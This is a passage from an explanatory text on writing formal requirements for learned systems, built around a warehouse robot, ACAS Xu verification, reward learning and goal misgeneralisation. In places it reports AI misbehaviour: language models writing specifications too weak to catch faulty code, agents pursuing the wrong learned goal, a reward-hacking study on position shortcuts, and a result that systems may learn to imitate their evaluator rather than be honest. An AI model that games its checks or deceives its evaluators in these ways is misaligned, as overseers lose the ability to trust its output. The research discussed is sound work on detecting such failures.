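A "not near" follows each "near" within a second, and the formula then no longer requires anything, so the robot can drive into the person without breaking the rule. The foreman may recognise this situation, because people walk behind shelf uprights all day. One remedy is to treat a person as near until the scanner has seen nobody for two seconds.

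*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which formalises dangerous traffic situations from a standard on automated driving, describes a tool called STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, looks at example behaviours that the tool generates, and revises the formula if those behaviours are not what the user meant. The authors found the tool useful even though they were trained in logic, but this is their impression rather than an experimental result.

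Hurley and colleagues suggest generating behaviours that satisfy a formula with almost no margin, since these are likely to be edge cases. For the rule □(moving → d ≥ 0.5), the program would show the robot passing someone at exactly half a metre, perhaps at full speed. The foreman might then say that half a metre is enough only when the robot is moving slowly.

People can find a bad example without knowing how to repair the formula. At the 2025 seminar, Alcino Cunha described a large study of students learning Alloy, a formal specification language. Chechik and colleagues report that counterexamples did not improve the students' performance, and that only hints that gave the error's exact location helped them at the time. It therefore makes sense for the foreman to judge the behaviour and for a specialist to change the formula.

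#### Checking that the condition ever occurs

Logicians call an "if" rule vacuously satisfied when it holds only because its condition is never true. Suppose the team replays 1,000 recorded trips and all of them satisfy the formula. If nobody came near the robot on 940 of them, only the other 60 tested the formula.

The team can detect this by replacing the required response with false, which turns the formula into □(near → false), equivalent to □ ¬near. A trip that satisfies this version never had a person near, so it passed the original formula without the response ever being required. If every trip satisfies it, the aisles may have been empty, or someone may have compared a distance in millimetres with a threshold in metres.

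The reverse substitution, replacing the condition with "true", gives □◇ stopped, which means that the robot keeps stopping. Any delivery robot does this because it halts at the packing station throughout the day. It therefore satisfies the original rule whatever it does around people, and deleting "near" from the formula would not change the result. The version with the one-second limit avoids this problem because a halt at the packing station ten minutes later comes too late.

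Greenman and colleagues say that vacuity checks guard against one kind of error, but that a formula can pass them and still be wrong. The formula for the flickering scanner, for example, would pass because its condition occurs constantly.

#### Checking that the rules can hold together

Making a vague rule precise can expose a conflict with another rule. Suppose that after an alarm the robot has to keep moving until it has left the escape route, which takes three seconds. It can still satisfy "eventually stops" by clearing the route and then stopping. But if people stay close to the robot throughout, it cannot also satisfy a rule that requires it to stop within one second.

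Asking a solver only whether some behaviour satisfies both rules would miss the conflict between them, because both hold when there is no alarm and nobody is near. To find the conflict, the team has to add that the alarm sounds while the robot is in the escape route and a person stays nearby. No behaviour then satisfies both rules. FRET's realizability check and the conflict check for SLEEC rules search for such circumstances automatically.

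### Formulas drafted by language models

Language models can turn a sentence into a formula in seconds, which makes checking more important. To measure how well they translate, researchers need a way to decide whether a generated formula has the right meaning.

Comparing the text of two formulas is too strict, because differently written formulas, such as □p and ¬◇¬p, can mean the same thing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses semantic equivalence as its main measure, so a formula counts as correct if it means the same as a reference formula. This is possible because each test item defines the names that may appear. The study also counts how many formulas are satisfiable and non-trivial. These checks catch only gross errors, as □(near → ◇ stopped) would pass both. The general-purpose models used for comparison, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so their scores would not show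 what current models can do.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six language models translated each of 15 requirements five times, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. They also measured each model's consistency as the share of matching pairs among its five translations of a requirement. If four formulas match and one differs, six of the ten pairs match and the score is 0.6. Two formulas match only if they have the same structure, ignoring differences in names and redundant brackets. A model can therefore score 1 by repeating the same wrong formula five times, and it scores lower if it alternates between □ p and ¬◇¬p, which are equivalent.

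When the names are not fixed in advance, a program can't easily tell whether two formulas are equivalent. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with this problem for formulas about what groups of agents can achieve together. If a translation doesn't match the reference exactly, another language model judges whether the two mean the same thing. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, and their translations must include every required reading. The judge may misread a sentence in the same way as the translator, so the protocol also tests how reliable the evaluation is.

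Passing a verifier is even weaker evidence that a specification says what was meant. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models a requirement and a program that might not meet it. When the program was faulty, the models sometimes wrote specifications that it still passed, because the specifications were too weak or described what the faulty program did. More elaborate prompts did not fully prevent this. The same could happen if a model drafted the warehouse rules after seeing recordings of the trained robot. If the robot usually passes people at 30 cm, a specification based on the recordings may present 30 cm as the rule.

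In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want engineers to check generated specifications for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, links to the system requirements and agreement with observed behaviour. They regard language models as assistants whose output needs independent checks. Most of the checks they list are sensible filters, but agreement with observed behaviour is useful only if someone has already judged that behaviour to be acceptable.

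#### Why a fluent translation back into English can mislead

Having the language model translate its formula back into English for the expert to approve catches some errors, such as a missing "not", but can miss errors in timing. For example, the model translates □(near → ◇ stopped) as "whenever a person is near, the robot eventually stops". This is nearly the sentence that the expert wrote, so the expert approves it, even though the formula still allows a ten-minute delay before the robot stops.

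Translating a formula back into English can also miss a mistake if the same model translates in both directions. For example, a model may translate "the light is on exactly once" into ◇(Red ∧ X □ ¬Red) and then translate the formula back into the same sentence, even though the formula allows the light to come on twice. Using a different model for the second translation might reveal the mistake, but people often make it too, so several models may have learned it from their writing.

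The experiments by Siu and colleagues and by Henkel and colleagues are the closest evidence on how people would handle such translations. In both, readers made many errors with English sentences that had an exact meaning, though neither used text written by a language model. More fluent text might lead to more errors if it gives readers less reason to stop and ask a question.

#### What a human reviewer can add

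Mauricio Castillo-Effen compared how people and language-model agents design search-and-rescue drones. According to his preliminary results, presented at the 2025 seminar, the agents wrote well-formed specifications but lost track of the context and settled details too early. He calls these specifications "specifictions". The human designers drew on knowledge that was not in the task description and reworked the problem several times before settling on what it meant. He concludes that people need to steer the process as well as inspect the output.

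A language model can help by proposing test cases. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) examines how well GPT-5 does this for specifications in Alloy. The paper covers only structural requirements, such as which objects may be connected, not behaviour over time. If the same model writes both the formula and the tests, one misreading of the requirement can affect both, so a person should confirm what each test is supposed to show.

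People have limited attention, so it is best to show them behaviours that distinguish one plausible formula from another. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) addresses users who know what they want but can't write it in temporal logic. Earlier methods required users to judge whether a proposed formula was equivalent to the intended one, which takes the expertise these users lack. With a distinguishing query, the user is instead asked about a behaviour on which the candidate formulas disagree.

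For the warehouse robot, a language model might generate eight versions of the stopping rule. The team shows the foreman a robot that stops three seconds after a person comes near. If he objects, the team discards every version that allows a three-second delay. When each answer removes half of the remaining versions, three questions are enough to find the one he means, provided it is among the eight. If none of the eight accounts for the flickering scanner, the chosen formula won't either, so the team still has to search for bad behaviour that the formula permits.

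## Stating requirements for a controller that is trained on data

The warehouse rules depend on a trained detector to recognise a person, and nobody can write a formula for "person" to check the detector against. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?" Engineers usually train a network for such a task because they can't write the rule, so they have to state the requirement in some other form.

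### "Pedestrian" defined by examples

Teams usually use a collection of labelled examples in place of a definition. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) calls this a "pointwise, non-comprehensive" specification, because it gives the right answer only for those examples. Suppose the warehouse team labels 100,000 scans, each made up of 360 distances, and the scanner distinguishes only 100 different distances. The labels then cover 10^5 of 10^720 possible scans. Two networks could match every label and still give different outputs for an unlabelled scan of a picker on a ladder.

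This makes certification difficult. Aviation standards expect engineers to refine an aircraft's requirements until every component has a correct and complete specification, and then to show that the software meets its specification exactly. Clavière and colleagues point out that engineers usually can't write such a specification for a network. Even if they could, training would not guarantee that the network followed it.

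*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) proposes listing the concepts behind a word like "pedestrian" and using them as a benchmark to find gaps in the dataset and the trained model. For the warehouse, the list might include people on ladders, people pushing carts, wheelchair users and anyone kneeling at a bottom shelf. If no scan shows a kneeling picker, the team knows to record one next. The list makes the examples more varied, but someone still has to decide borderline cases, such as whether a driver inside a forklift counts as a pedestrian.

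### Requirements based on human eyesight

People can recognise a car without being able to define one, so their performance can serve as a reference. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) requires that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

They measure the size of a change with a score, Δv, which runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the picture, and it rises as the picture loses visible information. About 2,000 people looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each kind. Hu and colleagues then found the Δv at which people's answers became significantly worse. For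 frost, this gives two requirements:

- **Correctness:** for changes up to Δv = 0.84, the network must be at least as accurate on the frosted pictures as on the originals.
- **Consistency:** for changes up to Δv = 0.91, the network must keep its original answer as often as it does when the change is barely visible.

A team could check the consistency requirement on unlabelled recordings from its own site. Neither requirement needs a definition of "car" beyond the judgements people already make.

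Both requirements compare the network only with itself. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network that gets a third of the original pictures and a third of the altered ones right still satisfies the correctness requirement. A team therefore needs a separate requirement for accuracy on clear pictures. The requirements also apply to averages, so a network could pass even if it fails badly on one rare kind of car.

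None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested passed with 95% confidence, but this is weaker evidence against them than it sounds. To pass, a network's estimated loss of accuracy plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of that estimate must not exceed zero. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, lost 0.45 percentage points when noise was added, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so its total was about 1.45 points. With the same uncertainty, a network that lost no accuracy would also fail, because it would have to be about one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clear ones to pass. Some losses were larger, up to 8 points on a set of small, low-resolution pictures.

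The limits also depend on the pictures. The frost limit for correctness was 0.84 on one set of photographs and 0.61 on the low-resolution set, so a warehouse would need its own experiment. The method may not suit the robot's laser scanner at all, because people have little practice in recognising a person from a list of 360 distance readings.

### What "90% accurate" leaves open

Many requirements for trained components contain a percentage. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed 770 requirements from missions and industrial projects with AI components and reduced them to 14 patterns in *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, which extends a comparison of classical and learning systems from *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns* (2023). Typical patterns require an average value of X, or an estimate within ±X with Y% confidence. Most of the requirements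 they collected for learning systems involve probabilities, whereas analysis of a classical system normally shows that a requirement holds or fails.

One example is TaxiNet, which uses a camera and a neural network to keep an aircraft near the centreline while it taxis. The aircraft must stay within a set distance of the centreline 95% of the time and on the runway 100% of the time. The 95% requirement can be read in two ways. If taxiing takes five minutes, the requirement could allow the aircraft to be too far from the centreline for 15 seconds on every trip, or for the whole of one trip in 20.

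The same ambiguity can decide whether a warehouse robot is safe. Suppose its detector misses a person in 10% of single frames, and someone is in view for 30 frames. The chance that it misses them in every frame depends on how the misses are distributed:

| Distribution of the misses | Chance of missing a person in all 30 frames |
|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 0.1³⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰ |
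| The detector never sees 1% of people, such as wheelchair users, and misses everyone else in 9.1% of frames, independently | 1 in 100 |
| The detector either sees a person in every frame or never sees them | 1 in 10 |

All three detectors miss 10% of frames, so a test that counts frames can't distinguish between them, but one that counts people can. A detector that is "90% accurate" may also miss more than 10% of people. For example, if nobody appears in 95% of the frames, a detector that never reports anyone is 95% accurate.

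Thirty frames is also a generous allowance. Suppose the scanner takes a reading every 0.2 s and has a range of 8 m. A runner and the robot get 0.9 m closer between readings, and the robot must start braking when they are 4.21 m apart. In the worst case, the detector gets only four readings before that point. If misses are independent, it fails in all four once in every 10,000 such encounters, which is quite possible in a busy warehouse. A useful requirement would therefore limit the chance of missing the same person four times in a row, for a specified range of people, clothing and lighting.

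The team also has to state how confident it wants to be. To show with 95% confidence that the detector fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Clavière and colleagues quote an aviation target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same calculation, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so testing alone cannot establish it.

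### Never, rarely and on average

A percentage can also enter the safety rule for the whole robot. Three forms of the rule look similar but permit very different behaviour:

| Form | Example | What it permits in 10,000 trips | Evidence needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | The moving robot never comes within 0.5 m of a person | No breach | One recording |
| Probability at most p | The chance of a breach on a trip is at most 0.001 | On average, 10 trips with a breach, however serious | Many trips and a chosen level of confidence |
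| Expected cost at most d | The average number of collisions per trip is at most 0.01 | On average, 100 collisions | Many trips and a chosen level of confidence |

Only "never" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. The other two apply to a whole population of trips, so a runtime monitor can't detect a violation from one trip and can only add to a count.

An expected-cost limit suits training because a learning algorithm can estimate an average from simulated trips and adjust the network to reduce it. But under a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip, a fleet of 50 robots that each make 200 trips a day could have 100 collisions a day. The limit can also treat many small harms as equal to one large harm. If a light touch costs 1 and a serious injury costs 100, a limit of 0.01 allows either one touch in 100 trips or one serious injury in 10,000 trips. Stakeholders might accept the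 touches but not the injury. This problem can occur even when the limit works as designed, so it is separate from mistakes in designing a reward.

Statements that are either true or false are also easier to combine, as Seshia notes. A robot that obeys each of 20 "never" rules obeys all of them together, but if it breaks each rule with a probability of up to 0.001, the chance that it breaks at least one may be as high as 0.02. Seshia's slides list flexibility and a better fit with optimisation as the advantages of numerical specifications, and recommend combining both kinds of specification.

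A team can put the probability in the domain assumption. For example, it might prove that the moving robot never comes within half a metre of a person, provided that the detector never misses anyone four times in a row and people run no faster than 3 m/s. It would then estimate how often the detector does miss someone four times in a row. The estimate would still be uncertain, but everyone could see which part of the argument was proved and which was measured.

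### Ten properties of an aircraft controller

A requirement can apply to the network alone or to the whole system that contains it. The difference became clear in research on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Every second, it chooses "clear of conflict" or a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to either side. The original design looked up the answer in a table of more than 2 GB, which was too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to imitate the table.

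In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues introduced a program that could prove statements about such networks for every input in a region, not just for sampled inputs. They tested ten properties. The third says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The network gives each piece of advice a score and the lowest score wins, so for every input in that region the property requires:

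score(clear) < score(other) must not hold for all four turns at once.

At least one turn must score as well as or better than "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applied. Seven of the ten properties held on every network for which Reluplex reached an answer, although for one of those seven it ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks. Two properties failed, and Reluplex reached no answer on the remaining one.

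One failure showed a problem with the requirement. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when the intruder is far away and much slower, and 35 of 36 networks failed this requirement. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant. They may be right, but relaxing a requirement after a system fails it is safe only if someone who understands the aircraft has examined the behaviour.

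None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart. The third would hold even if the network alternated between left and right every second and steered the aircraft straight into the intruder. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore studied the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and so changes the next input. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience, and an intruder flying in a straight line at constant speed. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

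The method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid and works backwards from the unsafe states to check whether the aircraft could have reached them from a normal starting position. It usually found a collision course within a minute, and replaying the examples on the original networks, without rounding, also produced near-collisions. In one example, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the advice turned it back into that path.

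They could not prove the rounded version safe across the full range of speeds, but they did prove it safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a near-collision. Random testing would probably have missed the more unusual cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average, nearly all with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. For aircraft whose altitudes were converging, most batches of that size produced none.

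These results come from early prototype networks, not a system in service, and they do not show that the networks made flying more dangerous overall. As Bak and Tran explain, a system can reduce the total number of near-collisions and still cause some that would not have happened without it. Such a system could meet a requirement based on the total but would violate one that forbids it from causing any near-collision.

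### Working backwards from the whole system

Seshia recommends starting with a property of the whole system, such as "the car always stays more than a set distance from any obstacle". This property does not refer to the network's inputs or outputs, so nobody has to define an obstacle in terms of pixels, and a simulator already has the position of every obstacle. In his example of an automatic braking system, one misclassified image made no difference to safety and another was a real hazard, but counting the network's errors would give both the same weight.

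The team that trains the network still needs a requirement for the network itself. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate one from the system-level property for an aircraft that taxis by camera. They first check the controller and the aircraft's motion assuming the network's estimates are perfect, which exposes faults that better vision could not fix. Then they work backwards from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway and rule out every estimate that could lead there. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption that is enough to keep the aircraft on the taxiway, so any network that violates it can let the aircraft leave.

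This solves the problem with the ACAS Xu properties, because the requirement on the network is enough to guarantee the system's safety. The rule against missing someone four times in a row was derived by hand, using the same kind of reasoning. But Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a real vision network meets its requirement, since nobody can model the camera, the light and the weather precisely. They suggest using the requirement to test and train the network, or to monitor it at runtime.

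A monitor also has to rely on the network's estimates of the aircraft's position rather than its true position, so it has to be stricter. In the warehouse, for example, four misses in a row look exactly like an empty aisle, so a monitor that received only the detector's output would have to stop the robot after four empty frames. In practice, the team would need a second sensor.

### What researchers have verified since

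Proving statements about the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. In 2017, the third property took an average of about 11 minutes per network. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), several programs settled individual ACAS Xu questions in seconds. Some newer methods calculate how likely a violation is instead of answering yes or no. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does this for the second property, but describes it as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the best advice, whereas the property in *Reluplex* forbids it as the worst. When the intruder is distant and slow, "clear of conflict" should normally be the best advice, so the later wording would forbid the right answer, and a faster program would not prevent this kind of error.

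ACAS Xu is unusual because its original table gives a right answer for every situation on its grid, so engineers can check the network against the whole table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified, open-source versions, one that avoids collisions by turning and one by climbing or descending. They run the network at every grid point and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. When running, the system checks the stored answers first and uses the network only if it finds none. The best networks were right for at least 97% of the grid, and the combined systems matched the table at every point while using far less memory.

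The guarantee applies only at the grid points, and real aircraft are nearly always between them. The system must either round its measurements to grid points or rely on a separate argument that covers the states in between. Matching the table also does not show that the table's advice avoids every collision, so someone still has to analyse the closed loop. The tables for the full ACAS X systems are up to 10,000 times larger, according to Christensen and colleagues.

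Verification of closed loops has progressed more slowly. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that most methods still examine the network alone, and that including its surroundings is often harder. The test problems in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include controllers with two layers of 25 units, five layers of 20, and a single layer of 500. These networks take only a handful of numerical inputs and are far simpler than one that drives a robot from camera images. For larger networks, a team may have to rely on a monitor, or on a proof that depends on an assumption about the network's output.

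### When a specification is too coarse to learn from

A correct requirement can still be useless for training. For example, "Reach the packing station without touching a shelf" is clear, but a robot that starts with random movements may almost never succeed, so it gets little information about which movements were good. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a method that automatically adds detail to such a specification.

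The method uses a language in which a task consists of regions to reach and regions to avoid, joined by "then" and "or". It turns the task into a graph in which each step leads from one region to another. When the controller performs a step too unreliably, AutoSpec studies its attempts and tries four changes in order:

1. Shrink the target to the part the controller has reached, and enlarge the area to avoid around places where it failed.
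2. Add a waypoint halfway along the successful routes.
3. Start the step only from places where it has tended to succeed.
4. Take a different route through the graph.

Every change must be a refinement, meaning that any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. For example, a robot that goes "through the wide aisle, then to the packing station, without touching a shelf" has also met the original requirement. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that all four changes are refinements.

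In simulated buildings, the changes raised the success rate considerably:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rooms, fixed layout | Near 0% | About 60% |
| 100 rooms, random layout | About 20% | About 60% |
| Target region that includes a trap | 15% | 85% |
| Dangerous narrow passage on the shortest route | 30% | 75% |
| Long route, with a waypoint added | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points from which the goal is unreachable | 40% | 80% |

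None of the tasks in the table reached the 99% target used in these experiments. The last row may also overstate the gain. If the second figure counts only attempts from the remaining starting points, part of the improvement comes from excluding starting points where the task had no chance of success.

AutoSpec needs some successful attempts to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a learning algorithm that spread its effort across all the steps, several steps never succeeded, so AutoSpec could not refine them. They also point out that no method can always find a suitable refinement, because the general problem is undecidable.

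The proof covers only what is in the original specification. If the team forgot to mention people, the robot can satisfy every refined version and still run into them. A refinement can also remove something stakeholders wanted but never wrote down. Suppose the packing station has four bays and the robot keeps failing to reach the one in the corner. AutoSpec may shrink the target to the other three, which is logically sound because the target was specified only as "the packing station". The picker who works in the corner would then get no deliveries, so the team should show her the refined specification before the robot starts work.

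## What a short formal statement can and cannot fix when the goal is learned

AutoSpec refines a task that somebody wrote down. A team can instead have a program infer the goal from people. In the warehouse, the program might learn from recorded drives by skilled operators (demonstrations), the foreman's choices between pairs of simulated drives (comparisons), or his ratings of drives the robot has made (feedback). This is called reward learning because the result is usually a reward function, a rule that scores each behaviour. The team then trains a controller to score well.

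Reward learning is attractive because the foreman can recognise a considerate drive without being able to define one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three difficulties with it. Most kinds of data fit several reward functions equally well, even with infinite data. Many methods also depend heavily on assumptions about how the data arose, and people usually can't interpret the learned reward function.

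Suppose everyone in the recorded drives wears an orange vest. "Slow down near people" and "slow down near orange vests" then both fit every recording, and more recordings from the same warehouse won't show which rule is intended. If the operators were hurrying to finish a shift, a program that assumes they always drove as well as they could will infer that small gaps are desirable. A written goal can contain the same mistakes, but a reader has a chance of finding them in the text.

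### Can anyone prove something about a learned word?

The doubt about formal methods for learned goals can be set out as an argument with two premises:

1. A proof needs terms whose meaning is fixed.
2. In a learned goal, the terms take their meaning from data.
3. Therefore a proof about a learned goal holds only relative to the learned terms.

The first premise is true, but it requires less than it seems to. A proof needs each term to keep the same meaning throughout. A trained detector meets that condition once its developers stop changing it, because it then gives the same answer for the same scan. A verifier can therefore define "person" as "whatever this detector reports as a person". The proof is then valid, but it doesn't cover someone kneeling at a bottom shelf if the detector misses them. If the team retrains the detector, the same formula has a new meaning and the earlier proof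 no longer applies.

The team can also prove a statement for several meanings at once. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using more than one specification, or a probability distribution over specifications, when no single one is adequate. If the robot provably keeps its distance from anything that any of five detectors reports, a person is still protected when four of them miss that person. But all five may miss the kneeling picker if none of their training scans showed one.

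The second premise is true of "person" and "considerate" but false of speed, force and distance. A speed limit of 0.3 m/s means the same before and after training, and anyone with a measuring instrument can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues endorse Seshia's advice to write the specification for the whole vehicle instead of its object detector. A team can therefore constrain a learned goal with a limit that is not itself learned from data.

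How much a physical limit achieves depends on the other words in the rule. "The robot never exceeds 0.3 m/s" contains no learned term, but "The moving robot never comes within 0.5 m of a person" combines a physical distance with a learned term, "person". The team could replace "a person" with "anything", but then the robot could never drive up to a shelf or the packing station. The team could instead limit the robot to 0.3 m/s everywhere, but a 60-metre trip that takes 40 seconds at 1.5 m/s would then take 200. Physical limits also miss harms unrelated to motion, such as delivering the wrong medicine, and a speed limit cannot apply to a system that only produces text.

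The conclusion therefore holds for any rule that keeps a learned word, but the proof is still worth having. Every proof about a machine depends on assumptions about the world, and a learned term adds one more for the team to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such an assumption. If the world model behind a proof is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

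The same calculation works for a detector. At one reading every 0.2 s, a one-minute trip has 300 steps. If the detector errs once in 1,000 steps, the proof guarantees only a 74% chance of a safe trip (0.999³⁰⁰). To guarantee 99%, the detector could err no more than about once in 30,000 steps. The true chance may be much higher, because most errors happen when nobody is close, but the proof doesn't establish that.

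### The agent that ran past the coin

Writing the goal down correctly does not ensure that training produces a controller that pursues it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

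The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The reward was correct throughout, but going right had earned the same score as getting the coin in every training level and was apparently easier to learn.

This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from incompetence by comparing two explanations of the system's behaviour in the new setting. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other as a device following a routine with no aim. Misgeneralisation has occurred if the system earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation fits its behaviour better. A system that gets stuck behind an obstacle would not qualify,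 because the first explanation would not fit better.

They found similar results in other games:

| Game | Regularity in training | Change in the test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin may be anywhere | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the upper right corner | The cheese may be anywhere | Goes to the upper right corner |
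| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem appear | Usually goes to the gem (89% of 102 runs) |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though only chests earn points |

The third game shows why no training method can solve the problem alone. Nothing in training indicates whether colour or shape matters, so going to the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines. They would have to say so, or provide examples in which the colour and shape do not always occur together.

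Such examples can be very effective. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

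Both remedies depend on someone knowing which regularity to break. A robot trained in one warehouse may learn "go to the east wall" instead of "go to the packing station". If the foreman knows that the station moves every December, the training team can move it in simulation.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes how training weighs the rare levels. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on a level. If the coin has moved in one level out of 1,000, ignoring it lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.1%, so ordinary training does little to correct the fault. A method that minimises the largest regret has to correct it, because the agent's regret is largest on that level. The paper proves that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation, while training on the average does not. In experiments, existing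 versions did better than average-based training but still sometimes failed. No version can help if the training program never generates a level with the coin elsewhere.

Another attempt let the agent keep learning in the new levels without telling it what earned points there. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that this agent learned to go for the coin. This is an easier problem than the original one, where the agent had no chance to adapt to the new levels.

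Language models show the same failure. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question is option A. Every label is correct, but the model learns to favour the position instead of the content. The study also looks for cases where a model's written reasoning supports the right answer but the model selects the rewarded letter.

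Accurate human feedback does not remove the ambiguity either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a system trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator rather than to be honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. Both behaviors receive the same feedback until the evaluator is wrong about something.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this failure from goal misspecification, in which the stated objective is a poor proxy and a system can score well by gaming it. A better formula can fix misspecification, but a more exact objective would have changed nothing in CoinRun, where the objective was already correct.

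A short formula can still help a tester detect a wrongly learned goal. If it says "The agent eventually reaches the coin", with a time limit, the tester will see the failure as soon as the agent runs on a level with the coin elsewhere. A safety rule also restrains a controller whatever goal it has learned. If a monitor enforces the half-metre rule, a robot that heads for the east wall in December will still deliver its crate to an empty corner, but it won't hit anyone on the way. Such rules protect only against the harms they list, though. Langosco and colleagues consider a capable system with the wrong goal more dangerous than an incompetent one because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

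### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should take this into account. In their example, a designer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, but she doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through lava because the reward contains no penalty for it.

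Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

w̃ is the reward she wrote, w\* the reward she intended, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The route ξ is one the robot would take there if it followed w̃, and φ(ξ) lists the route's features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. Multiplying the features by the intended weights gives the route's true value, and E averages this value over the routes the robot might choose. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and at large β she nearly always picks one of the best rewards.

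Bayes' rule turns this around, to give the probability of each intended reward once the robot has seen the written one:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β · w\*ᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w\*)

P(w\*) is the probability of w\* before the robot saw the reward Alice wrote, φ̃ is the average feature list under that reward, and Z̃ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows what the formula does. In the training environment, a route over grass saves 2 points compared with a route over dirt. Alice can write "avoid grass" or "ignore grass", and she writes "avoid grass". The robot starts with two equally likely ideas about what she intends: either crossing the grass costs 5 points or it costs nothing. With β = 1:

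| Intended cost of grass | True value of "avoid grass" | True value of "ignore grass" | Chance that she writes "avoid grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 95% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 / (1 + e²) = 12% |

The probability that the true penalty for grass is 5 points rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or 89%. The training environment contains no lava, so every reward Alice could write has the same true value there whether the true penalty for lava is 10 points or zero. Her choice therefore gives no information about lava, and the two possibilities stay at 50% each, even if her file lists a zero for lava.

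#### Should the robot cross?

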